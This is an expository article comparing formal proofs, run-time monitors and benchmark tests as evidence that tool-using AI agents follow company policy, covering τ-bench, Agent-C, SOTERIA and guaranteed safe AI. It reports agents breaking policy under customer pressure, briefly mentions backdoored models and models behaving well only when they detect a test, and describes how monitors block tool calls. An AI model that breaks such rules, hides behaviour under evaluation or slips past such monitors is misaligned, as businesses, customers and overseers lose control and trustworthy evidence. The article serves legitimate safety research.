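# Verifiable compliance by construction versus empirical evaluation of deployed AI agents

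## Proofs and tests as evidence about an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, together with the program that runs those calls. Companies have begun to let agents answer customers, issue refunds, rebook flights and draft quality records, all under rules set by company policy or law. Whoever is responsible for an agent needs evidence that it follows these rules. Engineers can build the system so that it cannot break a formally written rule and prove that it can't, or evaluators can run the agent many times and record what it does. Researchers disagree about how far proofs and tests can substitute for each other.

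### A shop agent and its trace

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built an online shop for testing customer service agents. It has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, a set of tools for reading and changing the database, and a written policy for the agent to follow. For example, the agent must identify the customer, by email address or by name and zip code, before it opens an order. Refunds for returned items may go only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card.

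To make a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, such as `get_order_details` and an order number. The surrounding program parses that text, runs the tool on the database and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a message to the customer instead of a call.

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's tool calls in one run, with their inputs and results. When an agent handles a product return properly, it first uses an email address to look up the customer's ID, then opens an order belonging to that ID, and finally submits a return that names the credit card used for the purchase. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trace that goes wrong at the first step. A customer named Sofia Li wanted to return a digital camera and gave her order number. The agent opened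 the order and disclosed its contents without verifying her identity, even though a second language model was supervising it.

A trace in this sense does not include the customer's words, but the shop's policy also requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to an order. Kamath and colleagues handle that rule by adding a tool that only records the customer's approval. A program can then check that the agent called this tool before changing the order, but not whether the customer really agreed.

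### From a rule to a guarantee

A specification is a rule written in a formal language so that a program can decide whether a trace satisfies it. In the language of Kamath and colleagues, the identification rule roughly requires every call to `get_order_details` to come after a successful customer lookup that returned the owner of that same order. The refund rule requires the payment method in a call to the return tool to match the one on record for the order or to have an identifier containing "gift_card".

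This translation is called formalization, and it can lose part of a rule's meaning even in so small a case. The policy requires an *existing* gift card, while the condition accepts any identifier with the right letters in it. The gap does no harm in this shop because Yao and colleagues programmed the tools to reject a payment ID that is missing from the customer's profile. They relied on the agent alone to follow other rules. In the airline version of the test, for example, the booking tool does not stop an agent from charging for the wrong number of bags.

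An agent's conformance is the share of runs in which it violated none of its specifications. Its task success is the share of runs in which it also completed the task as intended. An agent that turns every customer away scores 100% on conformance and zero on task success. Kamath and colleagues found a smaller gap when they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, on the shop's 115 ordinary tasks with only the written policy to guide it. They measured 93% conformance and 77% task success. Conformance also leaves out every rule that nobody formalized. For example, the shop forbids its agent to give subjective recommendations, but a list of tool calls doesn't show whether the agent gave any.

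Compliance by construction means building a system so that, under stated assumptions, no run can violate its specifications. One method is design-time synthesis, in which engineers derive a plan, program or controller from the specifications before use, with a proof that it satisfies them. For the shop, the result might be a controller with two states, "customer unknown" and "customer identified", where the tools for opening orders are available only in the "customer identified" state. The other method is a run-time monitor, a program that checks each proposed tool call before it executes and blocks any that would violate the specifications. Given Sofia Li's request, a monitor would add the proposed call to the trace so far, find no earlier lookup, and block the call.

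Either way, the guarantee depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. For the monitor, this includes the code that extracts tool calls from the model's text, the function that looks up an order's payment method, and the database. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the tools' data while the agent is working. The language model is not in the trusted base, because the monitor blocks a forbidden call regardless of why the model produced it. Most of the method's appeal is that it works without anyone having to understand the model first.

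### Three things called verification

The word "verification" covers three undertakings that are easy to confuse.

One approach is to prove a property of the neural network. For the shop, this would be a theorem that the model never writes an order lookup before an identification, whatever the customer types. Another is to prove a property of the program around the network. This proof assumes the model may output any text and shows that the program passes on only permitted calls. A third approach is to check each action as the model proposes it. This shows whether one call is permitted, given one trace, but establishes nothing about later calls. The last two often occur together, because an engineer can prove that the checking program is correct.

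Most current guarantees for language-model agents concern the surrounding program or the individual action. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for protecting the integrity of information, judges it currently impractical to statically verify a whole system that contains a large language model, and treats run-time checking as a complement to static verification rather than a replacement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. Its verification categories are model checking of plans, static analysis of workflows and code, theorem proving against formal contracts, and criticism by another language model, with benchmarks alongside. None of these is a proof about a language model's own weights. The review would have included such a proof if it had concerned agents' plans, but it excluded three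 papers on neural-network verification because they did not.

By the review's count, 15 of the 38 studies check before execution, 8 during it and 6 afterwards, while the rest have no fixed moment. These counts are rough, since a repeat search found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed. Most methods that check before execution need a finite workflow laid out in advance, so they suit a fixed approval process better than the shop, where the agent's next step depends on what the customer types.

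### How a test of the agent works

The tests in *τ-bench* need no human judge. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never receives. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can have only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The agent gets the policy and the tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the single end state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and checks that the agent's messages contained the figures she asked for. The run passes only if both checks succeed. To make sure that each task has a single correct outcome, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguous instructions.

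The same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, so τ-bench also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the chance that *all* of k independent attempts at a task succeed. If an agent passes a task in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the fraction of all possible sets of k runs in which every run passed. These estimates are then averaged over tasks. An agent that passes 6 runs out of 8 has a pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^2 of only 15/28, or about 0.54. GPT-4o, the best model in the paper's 2024 tests, passed just over 60% of single retail attempts, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Those scores are now out of date, but the difference between passing once and passing every time still matters to a shop with thousands of customers a day.

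*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the design by giving the customer tools as well. In its telecom tasks, the agent has to talk a simulated customer through steps such as switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone, and a program then checks whether the phone's service works. Annotators read 50 retail conversations and found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of them, including 12% where the error made the task impossible. In telecom, where the tools constrain the simulated customer more tightly, the rates were 16% and 6%. A test score therefore has something like a trusted base of its own, which includes the simulated customer, and some of the failures counted against the agent come from errors in the test.

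Passing also doesn't show that an agent obeyed the policy. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could break the policy by entering a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still leave the database in the correct state. When they removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its passes evidently depended more on common sense than on the written rules. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, the score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. To measure conformance, an evaluator has to inspect the trace as well as the outcome, as Kamath and colleagues did when they reused these tasks. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a system from the same year that uses a single formal specification both to score finished traces and to block calls that would violate it.

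### What follows from a proof, a test and an audit

A guarantee is a conditional statement about all runs:

> If the assumptions A hold, then every run of the system satisfies the specification φ.

The proof by Kamath and colleagues has this form. They show that if the trace so far satisfies the specification and their procedure releases a tool call, the longer trace also satisfies it. It follows by induction that every run that ends normally satisfies the specification. This conclusion is not probabilistic, and it holds even if the customer is hostile. However, A may be false in the actual shop, or φ may not be quite the rule the owner intended, and the proof does not help detect either problem.

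An evaluation supports a statistical statement:

> In n sampled runs, k failed, so the failure rate under similar conditions probably lies in a certain range around k/n.

The width of that range depends mostly on n. An evaluator can make the inference without knowing how the agent was built, and it covers faults that a proof would assume away. If the payment lookup is broken, for example, refunds will go to the wrong place in the test too. The evaluator can also grade things that nobody has formalized, such as whether the agent explained the refund correctly.

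It is hard to tell which conditions are similar enough to those of a test for its result to apply. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 further retail tasks in which the customer presses for something the policy forbids. In one, Mia Garcia paid by credit card but demands her refund through PayPal, and threatens to complain if the agent declines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to process that refund even though its instructions included the rule against it. Its conformance was 24% over the 17 tasks, compared with 93% on the ordinary ones. The model, shop and policy were the same in both sets, yet nobody could have predicted either figure from the other.

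In an audit, someone independent of the maker examines a wider range of material: the system, its records and the maker's procedures. At the shop, an auditor might read a sample of past refunds, ask who approved the specifications, and check whether anyone repeats the tests when the shop switches to a new model. Some rules apply to people and are hard to check any other way. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, cite a rule from drug manufacturing that the person who investigates a defect must not also approve the remedy. The auditor then judges whether the evidence can be relied on, and that judgment is only as reliable as the records and the auditor.

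### Rules about "never" and rules about "eventually"

The type of rule determines what a proof or a monitor can deliver. A safety rule requires that something never happen, such as the shop's rule that the agent must never open an order before identifying the customer. A violation occurs at a definite point in the trace, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. A liveness rule requires that something eventually happen, such as the shop's rule that the agent must transfer the customer to a human if a request lies outside the agent's powers. No unfinished trace violates this rule, because the transfer may still come.

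The computer scientist Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce exactly the safety rules. It can prevent a bad refund by stopping the agent, but it cannot bring about a transfer. Jay Ligatti and colleagues later showed that monitors able to suppress and insert actions can enforce strictly more. Such a monitor could make the transfer call itself, but it would first have to recognize that the request was out of scope, which depends on what the conversation means. Any monitor can only observe some events, such as a customer leaving halfway through. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on run-time checks for agents, points to earlier work that separates such events from actions a monitor can prevent.

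Work on agents reflects this asymmetry. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) presents a design that checks every change of state against fixed safety conditions, and defers liveness to a follow-up paper. Kamath and colleagues' language can express rules such as "after this call, that call must follow". Their system lets a run continue as long as some continuation could still satisfy the rule. If the model tries to finish before making the required call, the run ends with an error marker, and their theorem about complete runs covers only those that end without one. The system therefore reports a missed duty but does not guarantee that the duty will be performed. Dantas and colleagues use "safety property" more broadly, for any formula in temporal logic (a formal language for the order of events), including formulas about what must eventually happen.

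Tests avoid this difficulty with liveness because a finished run shows whether the transfer took place. Completing the customer's task is also a liveness requirement, meaning something that must eventually happen, so an agent can satisfy every safety rule and still be useless if it never completes the task.

There are three competing views of how proofs and tests should count as evidence. The first is that proof can replace much testing, because a theorem that every run obeys a rule makes it pointless to sample runs for violations of that rule. The second is that only observed behavior counts, because a proof's assumptions and specification remain guesses about the deployment setting until somebody watches the agent work there. The third is that proofs and tests must each cover what the other cannot. Rombach and colleagues hold a version of this third view. They want the structure of the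 process to rule out skipped steps and missing approvals, and separate checks to catch errors of meaning that no structure can exclude.

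## The case for proving compliance before deployment

The view that proof can replace much testing starts from what a rule demands and how little a test can rule out. For an agent that acts through tools, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many of the rules that bind a company are binary, so a single violation breaks them.
2. A violation that someone detects afterwards has still occurred, and a regulator may treat it as a finding.
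3. A test samples an agent's runs, while a proof covers all of them.
4. A guarantee enforced at the point where the agent calls its tools survives a change of model or a hostile user.
5. AI is making proofs cheaper to write.

If all five hold, a company that can formalize a rule should prove that its agent obeys it before the agent meets a customer.

The first two premises are about rules more than agents. The drug-manufacturing rule that whoever investigates a defect must not approve the remedy makes no allowance for occasional violations. A plant that separates the two roles in 999 of 1,000 cases has still broken the rule once, and an inspector who finds that record can cite the plant for it. Detection also comes too late for some harms. Once the shop agent had disclosed an order to a customer it had not identified, no audit could undo the disclosure. These premises are weaker where a company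 can reverse the mistake, as with a refund to the wrong card, and they don't fit duties that are a matter of degree, such as a duty to take reasonable care.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues at length for the third premise. It points out that testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users got around its precautions within a day. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is extremely hard to detect without knowing the trigger, or a model might recognize a test and behave well only there. Even an accurate record can become outdated. If human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars, for example, a car's past mileage is weaker evidence of its future safety. The shop agent is a small example of the same problem, since its conformance dropped when customers pressed it to break the rules.

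Dalrymple and colleagues accept tests as only part of the evidence. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports engineering with explicit models, but not proof in particular, because structural engineers calculate safety margins and don't prove that a bridge will stand.

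The fourth premise follows from how a run-time monitor works. The monitor's proof assumes nothing about the model or the customer, so it still holds for a new model, whereas evaluators have to repeat their tests. The proof doesn't guarantee that the new model will be as useful, since a monitor can keep a worse model compliant even if that model never gets a customer a refund.

Until recently, the main obstacle to proving compliance was a shortage of specialists who can write formal specifications and proofs. In a 2025 cybersecurity talk, *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, Miyazono argued that AI could soon close this skills gap, and that the need is growing because AI-generated code is spreading so quickly. The title implies a division of labor in which people set the rules and the AI system has to prove that it follows them. Finding a proof is hard, but a small program can check one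 mechanically and reject it if it is wrong, so nobody needs to trust the AI that wrote it. However, Nora Ammann noted in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research program, that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to audit.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. They use "safety" to cover the most important requirements of any kind, not only rules about what must never happen.

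Their definition of a guaranteed safe system sets a condition on each part:

- The specification encodes the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification, and errs on the side of caution where feasible.

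A quantitative guarantee need not be absolute. Roughly, it has this form:

> Relative to the world model W, the probability that the system violates the specification φ is at most p.

A proof that no violation can occur shows that the probability of a violation, p, is zero. If engineers can't find such a proof, a proven upper bound on p also counts. So does an estimate that would converge on a valid bound given enough computing time, but this is much weaker because the estimate may still be wrong when the computation stops.

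The world model can also be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this with a simple bound. Suppose a proof shows that the system satisfies its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Even a flawless proof can therefore give a weak guarantee over a long deployment. If ε is 0.001, the lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

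They also grade specifications and world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7. A written policy that a language model interprets, like the shop's, is level 2. Handwritten formal rules for limited properties, like the identification rule, are level 3, and a level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every context. World models run from level 0 to level 5. Level 1 is a simulator learned from data, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model verified as a sound abstraction of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

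### Tool calls and effects in the world

People who say that an agent "provably complies" may be making a modest claim about which tool calls can occur, such as "every refund call names a permitted payment method." Or they may be making a more ambitious claim about what happens in the world as a result, such as "the agent never causes a customer to lose money," which depends on banks, fraudsters and what the customer does next. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that claims of this kind need a world model, because without one a verifier can check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but not what outcomes they lead to.

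| | Modest claim | Ambitious claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The specification defines | permitted calls, given the trace so far | acceptable outcomes, often using words like "harm" |
| The proof needs a model of | the checking program and the data it reads | everything the system could bring about that matters to the rule |
| People in the proof | may type anything | must react in ways the model allows for |
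| In deployment | every action must pass through the checked tools | the real world must also stay within the model |

An especially important difference is how the two account for human behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviors instead and requiring the specification to hold for every one. A monitor on tool calls in effect allows for every possible behavior, and this works because its rule is only about calls. If the rule were about harm, some possible behavior would almost always lead to a violation, and the proof would fail. An engineer who wants to prove a claim about harm therefore has to exclude some behaviors, and then needs evidence that people won't behave that way.

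The five premises at the start of this section support only the modest claim. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) defend the ambitious one in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that the computations of artificial general intelligence (AGI) endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so it is enough to control the actions. Even an AI system that nobody understands could be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. They conclude that this is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI, as opposed to AGI that merely turns out to be safe. If a guarantee means a proof, this conclusion is nearly true by definition. The argument depends mainly on the premise that "physical, digital, and social systems" can all be precisely modeled as formal systems.

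### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson disputed this premise in 2024. He argued that any proof about an AI system in the physical world is about a "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain" representation of that world. One of his examples was the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of internal design errors, but no proof about the landing, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

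*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a coauthor of the framework, accepts that a guarantee is about a model but argues that the model only has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, and need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 without predicting its exact value. Dickson had also objected that nobody can measure the initial state of the world in enough detail, and the paper replies that a bound needs less data than a forecast. If observations during use don't match the model, a run-time monitor can switch the system to a more cautious backup.

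Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that refuse to run without a proof of safety. Dickson thought that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body. In reply, a coauthor proposed modeling only how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and certifying the virus only if none of these interactions could get it into a cell. This would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, and the coauthor concedes that the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called a proof about biology "wildly past the state of the art" and noted that about 40% of the RNA in humans is still unknown. The simplified model makes the problem smaller, but showing that the model is sound would still take experiments.

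Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answered that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, which seems right. They also argued that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is less convincing, because no human might be able to audit the AI system's model. They themselves expect that accuracy and interpretability may sometimes conflict.

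Dickson also accused the framework's advocates of promising failure rates of zero. The coauthor calls this a false dichotomy, since a proven 1% bound on the failure rate is also a guarantee. That reply fairly describes the 2024 framework, though Tegmark and Omohundro had promised more. Dickson also objected that guarantees would cover only short periods. The coauthor proposes designing systems that need only short-term guarantees. In one such design, the verifier checks that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety a few steps from now. If the main controller is about to take the system to a point where the backup could no longer do so, the backup takes over.

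The two sides agree about chatbots. Dickson did not expect any chatbot to come with a proof that it will never misinform, and the reply concedes that natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. The coauthor prefers domains with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains. A customer service agent is a mixed case because its tool calls are easy to specify but its conversations are not.

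Dickson and the coauthor disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expected AI to improve theorem proving but not the modeling and specification that come first, at least not before AI itself had become too dangerous. The coauthor responds that AI assistants could draft parts of a model and produce counterexamples that reveal gaps, while people audit the result. The coauthor also cites a rise from 26% to 63% in a year on miniF2F, a benchmark for automated theorem proving. That figure is now old, and it measures only theorem proving, which Dickson already expected AI to improve.

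His last objection was about how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. The reply suggests trustworthy hardware and cryptographic authentication that would tie a certificate to a particular system. In 2026, Ammann still listed the problem among the program's open challenges.

The modest claim avoids many of these difficulties. Nobody has to predict what people or cells will do, and a proof by induction over tool calls covers runs of any length. But the rover example still applies, since a correct monitor can run on a faulty machine or read a wrong record. If such a fault can occur at any call, the formula (1 − ε)^n applies to the shop too. AI may also fail to help with the specification, which people have to write here just as in the ambitious case. The objection about identity applies in full, because a regulator who reads the shop's proof can't tell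 from outside whether the monitor it describes is the one now checking refunds.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59m to Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched and which has been running since mid-2024. The program originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

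ARIA has since cancelled the strand of the program that would have developed specialized machine-learning capabilities. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, so many of those capabilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18m earmarked for that work to tools for formal modeling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the pace of progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

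Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The program is now starting with cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices later. The immediate work is much closer to the modest claim, because engineers can specify software far more exactly than its effects on society. HACMS, an American defense research program, provides a precedent. Its formally verified components, including the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

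ARIA is funding attempts to break into cybersecurity products as well as work to verify them. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes awards of £2.5m to £3.5m per team for products that are verified with AI, while a separate team uses AI tools to try to break in. The next deadline for proposals is October 31, 2026.

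## How an agent is built so that it cannot break a formal rule

The methods for proving the modest claim that certain tool calls can never occur predate language models. Logicians and control engineers have long studied how to derive a program from a rule so that the program follows the rule whatever its environment does. Nobody can derive a language model this way, so engineers add a component outside the model that they can prove correct, such as a check on each call, a plan, a wrapper for the model's output, or a process that determines which tools are available.

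### Synthesis as a game

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for an algorithm that would take a formula relating a circuit's inputs to its outputs and either construct a circuit that always satisfies it or report that none exists. Researchers now usually treat this problem as a game. A controller chooses the outputs, an environment chooses the inputs, and the controller wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the formula. A controller that wins against every possible input sequence is a correct program. Treating the environment as an opponent, even when it isn't hostile, ensures that the proof covers everything it might do.

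In the 1980s the control engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a version for factories and similar systems. They divided events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. Their supervisor disables as few events as possible and does not choose which of the remaining ones happens next. This fits an agent well, because a program can block the model's tool calls but can't control what the customer types or what the database returns.

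In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner extended synthesis to specifications in linear temporal logic, which can also express that something must eventually happen. They showed that the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, which is one reason engineers rarely synthesize whole systems. In 2015 Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed synthesizing a much smaller component, called a shield, and attaching it to a system too complex to verify. The shield monitors the system's inputs and outputs and replaces an output only when necessary to keep the system within the specification. It enforces only a few critical rules, but engineers can build it without knowing how the system works inside.

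### A controller for the shop

Suppose the shop has one rule, that the agent must never obtain the details of an order that isn't the customer's. Suppose also that the shop offers a "guest session" tool, invented here for illustration, which opens whatever order number the customer types. Seven states are enough to describe the situation:

| State | Who moves next | Possible moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
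| Unknown | agent | identify the customer → Identified; open an order → Lookup; start a guest session → Guest |
| Identified | agent | list the customer's orders → Listed; open an order → Lookup |
| Listed | agent | open an order on the list → Open; open any other order → Lookup |
| Guest | customer | type an order number → Lookup |
| Lookup | database | return the customer's own order → Open; return someone else's → Disclosed |
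| Open | agent | submit a return → Listed; close the order → Listed |
| Disclosed | nobody | none |

Synthesis works backward from the violation:

1. Mark Disclosed, because the rule forbids it.
2. Mark Lookup, because the database may return someone else's order and the agent can no longer intervene.
3. Mark Guest, because every number the customer types leads to Lookup.
4. Stop, because in each remaining state the agent has at least one move to an unmarked state.

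In general, W starts as the set of all unmarked states. A state stays in W if it is the agent's turn and *some* move leads to W, or if it is anyone else's turn and *every* move leads to W. The procedure repeats this test until W stops shrinking. If the starting state drops out of W, no controller can keep the rule, and the engineers learn this before deployment.

The last step is to delete every agent move that leads to a marked state. Here, that removes four moves: opening an order from Unknown, opening one from Identified, opening an order that is not on the list, and starting a guest session. The moves that remain are the controller:

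- In Unknown, identify the customer.
- In Identified, list the customer's orders.
- In Listed, open an order on the list.
- In Open, submit a return or close the order.

The proof is by induction. The run starts in W, and every move that remains available to the agent, or that anyone else can make, keeps it in W. The controller is also maximally permissive in Ramadge and Wonham's sense, because after any deleted move, the database's behavior could have determined whether the rule was broken.

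Synthesis used the rule and the table to derive a precaution that the rule didn't mention: listing the customer's orders first. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) includes nearly the same precaution among 33 specifications for a retail agent. It requires any order the agent opens to appear in a user profile the agent has already retrieved. The researchers had a language model draft the specifications, then checked them by hand and added missing cases.

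The guest session shows why it helps to look ahead. Starting a guest session breaks no rule, so a monitor that only compared the next call with the rule would allow it. By the time the database replied, it would be too late to block anything. Most monitors for language-model agents avoid this problem because their specifications already state the rule as a condition on a call. The people and language models that write those specifications look ahead before the agent is deployed.

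Designers of such monitors rarely build an automaton. The shop has 1,000 orders, and whether a call is allowed depends on the order and customer it concerns, so it is easier to evaluate a logical formula on the actual trace. Designers also can't rely on the tools to enforce the policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that a tool may execute any well-formed call even if the policy forbids the result, and the agent then appears to have succeeded.

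### Checking each call with a constraint solver

Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, uses Z3, a constraint solver. Such a program takes a set of logical constraints and searches for values that satisfy all of them, or for a proof that none exist. Each tool call goes through these steps:

1. The model generates a tool name and its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts in the tools' data that the rules mention, such as an order's payment method.
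3. It appends the call to the trace, translates the trace and the specification into logic, and asks Z3 whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the specification.
4. If Z3 answers yes, Agent-C releases the call. Otherwise it discards the call and the model tries again.

After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C issues a harmless call that records an error for the model to read. It also discards a proposed call if Z3 reaches no answer within its two-minute limit. An undecided case can therefore leave a customer without a refund, but it can't cause a violation.

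Step 3 checks a weaker condition than the synthesis game does. A winning controller must satisfy the rule however the environment replies, while Z3 checks only that some possible future satisfies it. The difference doesn't affect the identification rule, because the call itself breaks that rule. It matters when one call obliges the agent to make another later. Suppose the shop required the agent to record the customer's approval after preparing an exchange. Z3 would allow the preparation because the customer might approve, but if the customer then refused, the agent could not meet the obligation. Agent-C's specifications also can't refer to the output of the current call or a later one, so a rule about what the database returns, like the one in the automaton, has to be rewritten as a condition on earlier calls.

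Agent-C can steer open-weight models more closely than those run by commercial providers. With an open-weight model, it has access to the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word), so when an argument or tool name fails, it can back up to the start of that part and regenerate only that. Commercial providers don't expose all these probabilities, so Agent-C has to request a whole new call from their models. Both methods give the same guarantee, but requesting whole calls uses more tokens. In a test with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the ordinary retail tasks, it used about 31% more input tokens and 67% more output tokens than backing up. It also lowered task success from 42% to 37%.

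Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Judging by the task counts, these averages combine 165 ordinary tasks with 34 in which a customer presses for something forbidden. Without Agent-C, both models broke a rule in about 30% of runs on the ordinary airline tasks, which lowered their averages considerably.

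Task success rose too, though by less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 76.5% to 80.5% on the ordinary retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on the airline tasks. GPT-5 gained 2.6 points on retail and 4.8 on airline. Some gain is to be expected, because a run with a violation counts as a failure, and blocking the bad call gives the agent a chance to finish properly. The effect was much larger for Qwen3-8B, whose conformance on the retail tasks rose from 23% to 100% and task success from 11% to 42%. The checks also made runs slower. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without any guard.

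### Why a solver might leave some violations

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, similarly run the Z3 solver before each tool call and block calls that violate a constraint. They translate the policy into constraints with a language model's help and human guidance. They report that this reduced violations on τ-bench while maintaining overall accuracy, but they do not claim to have eliminated violations.

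If the solver checks every call against every rule that the evaluator scores, and has the right facts, no violation should remain, so any that does must come from a failure of one of these conditions. For example, Winston and colleagues' constraints refer to state that the agent can observe, so an agent that hasn't looked something up, or has recorded it wrongly, could pass the check with a forbidden call. Agent-C instead looks up the payment method in the tools' own data. A constraint might also mistranslate the policy, or a sentence of the policy might have no constraint at all.

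Another gap is that a run-time monitor can't enforce a rule its language can't express. When He and colleagues translated their specifications into the format of AgentSpec, an earlier run-time monitor, they still counted between 7 and 21 violations per model over 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues, who also used AgentSpec for comparison, note that monitors of this kind can't express rules about the tools' data.

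The difference between "fewer" and "none" may also come from how researchers count violations. Kamath et al. and He et al. count violations of the formal specifications that their own systems enforce, so a score of 100% mainly confirms that the enforcement code works. He et al. also corrected some specifications and added missing ones while auditing their results. Had they scored their runs against the written policy instead, the count might not have been zero.

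### Proving a plan before the first call

A monitor can block a bad tool call but doesn't provide an alternative. SOTERIA, a system by He and colleagues, addresses this by having the model write a plan and proving the plan correct before any tool runs.

A plan is a small program made of states, tool calls and conditions for moving from one state to the next. He and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that must cancel a reservation under two rules. It must first check that the passenger hasn't already flown any part of the trip, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The model writes a plan that looks up the reservation, computes the hours since booking, and cancels if the answer is 24 or less, but the plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip.

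SOTERIA translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic prover. The translation keeps a log of the calls made along each path, and at every end state it asserts, roughly:

> For every cancellation in the log, there is an earlier check on the same reservation that confirmed no flights had been flown.

On the path that cancels, the log contains a cancellation but no check, so the proof fails. SOTERIA sends the model an explanation of the failure and asks for a corrected plan, up to eight times in the main experiments.

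Dafny also checks that every tool call meets the tool's stated requirements and that the plan never gets stuck between states. The proof must hold for every result that the tools' descriptions allow, so the tools are the opponent in the synthesis game. The method works only for plans without loops, and only if the tools behave as described. To keep plans short, the model can call prepared sub-plans for standard procedures such as a refund. The prover treats each sub-plan as a single tool with its own requirements and guaranteed results.

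If the model can't produce a fully verified plan in time, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified one. During the run, the agent receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in. The agent can deviate from the plan, so a monitor checks each call against the specifications. When the monitor blocks a call, the flowchart shows which steps are still open.

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four models on 207 tasks and found no violations. Besides the airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, they used 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long procedures that involve files, databases and other software. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, were:

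| | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conformance without a guard | 82.0% | 87.7% | 55.8% |
| Conformance with SOTERIA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Task success without a guard | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Task success with SOTERIA | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
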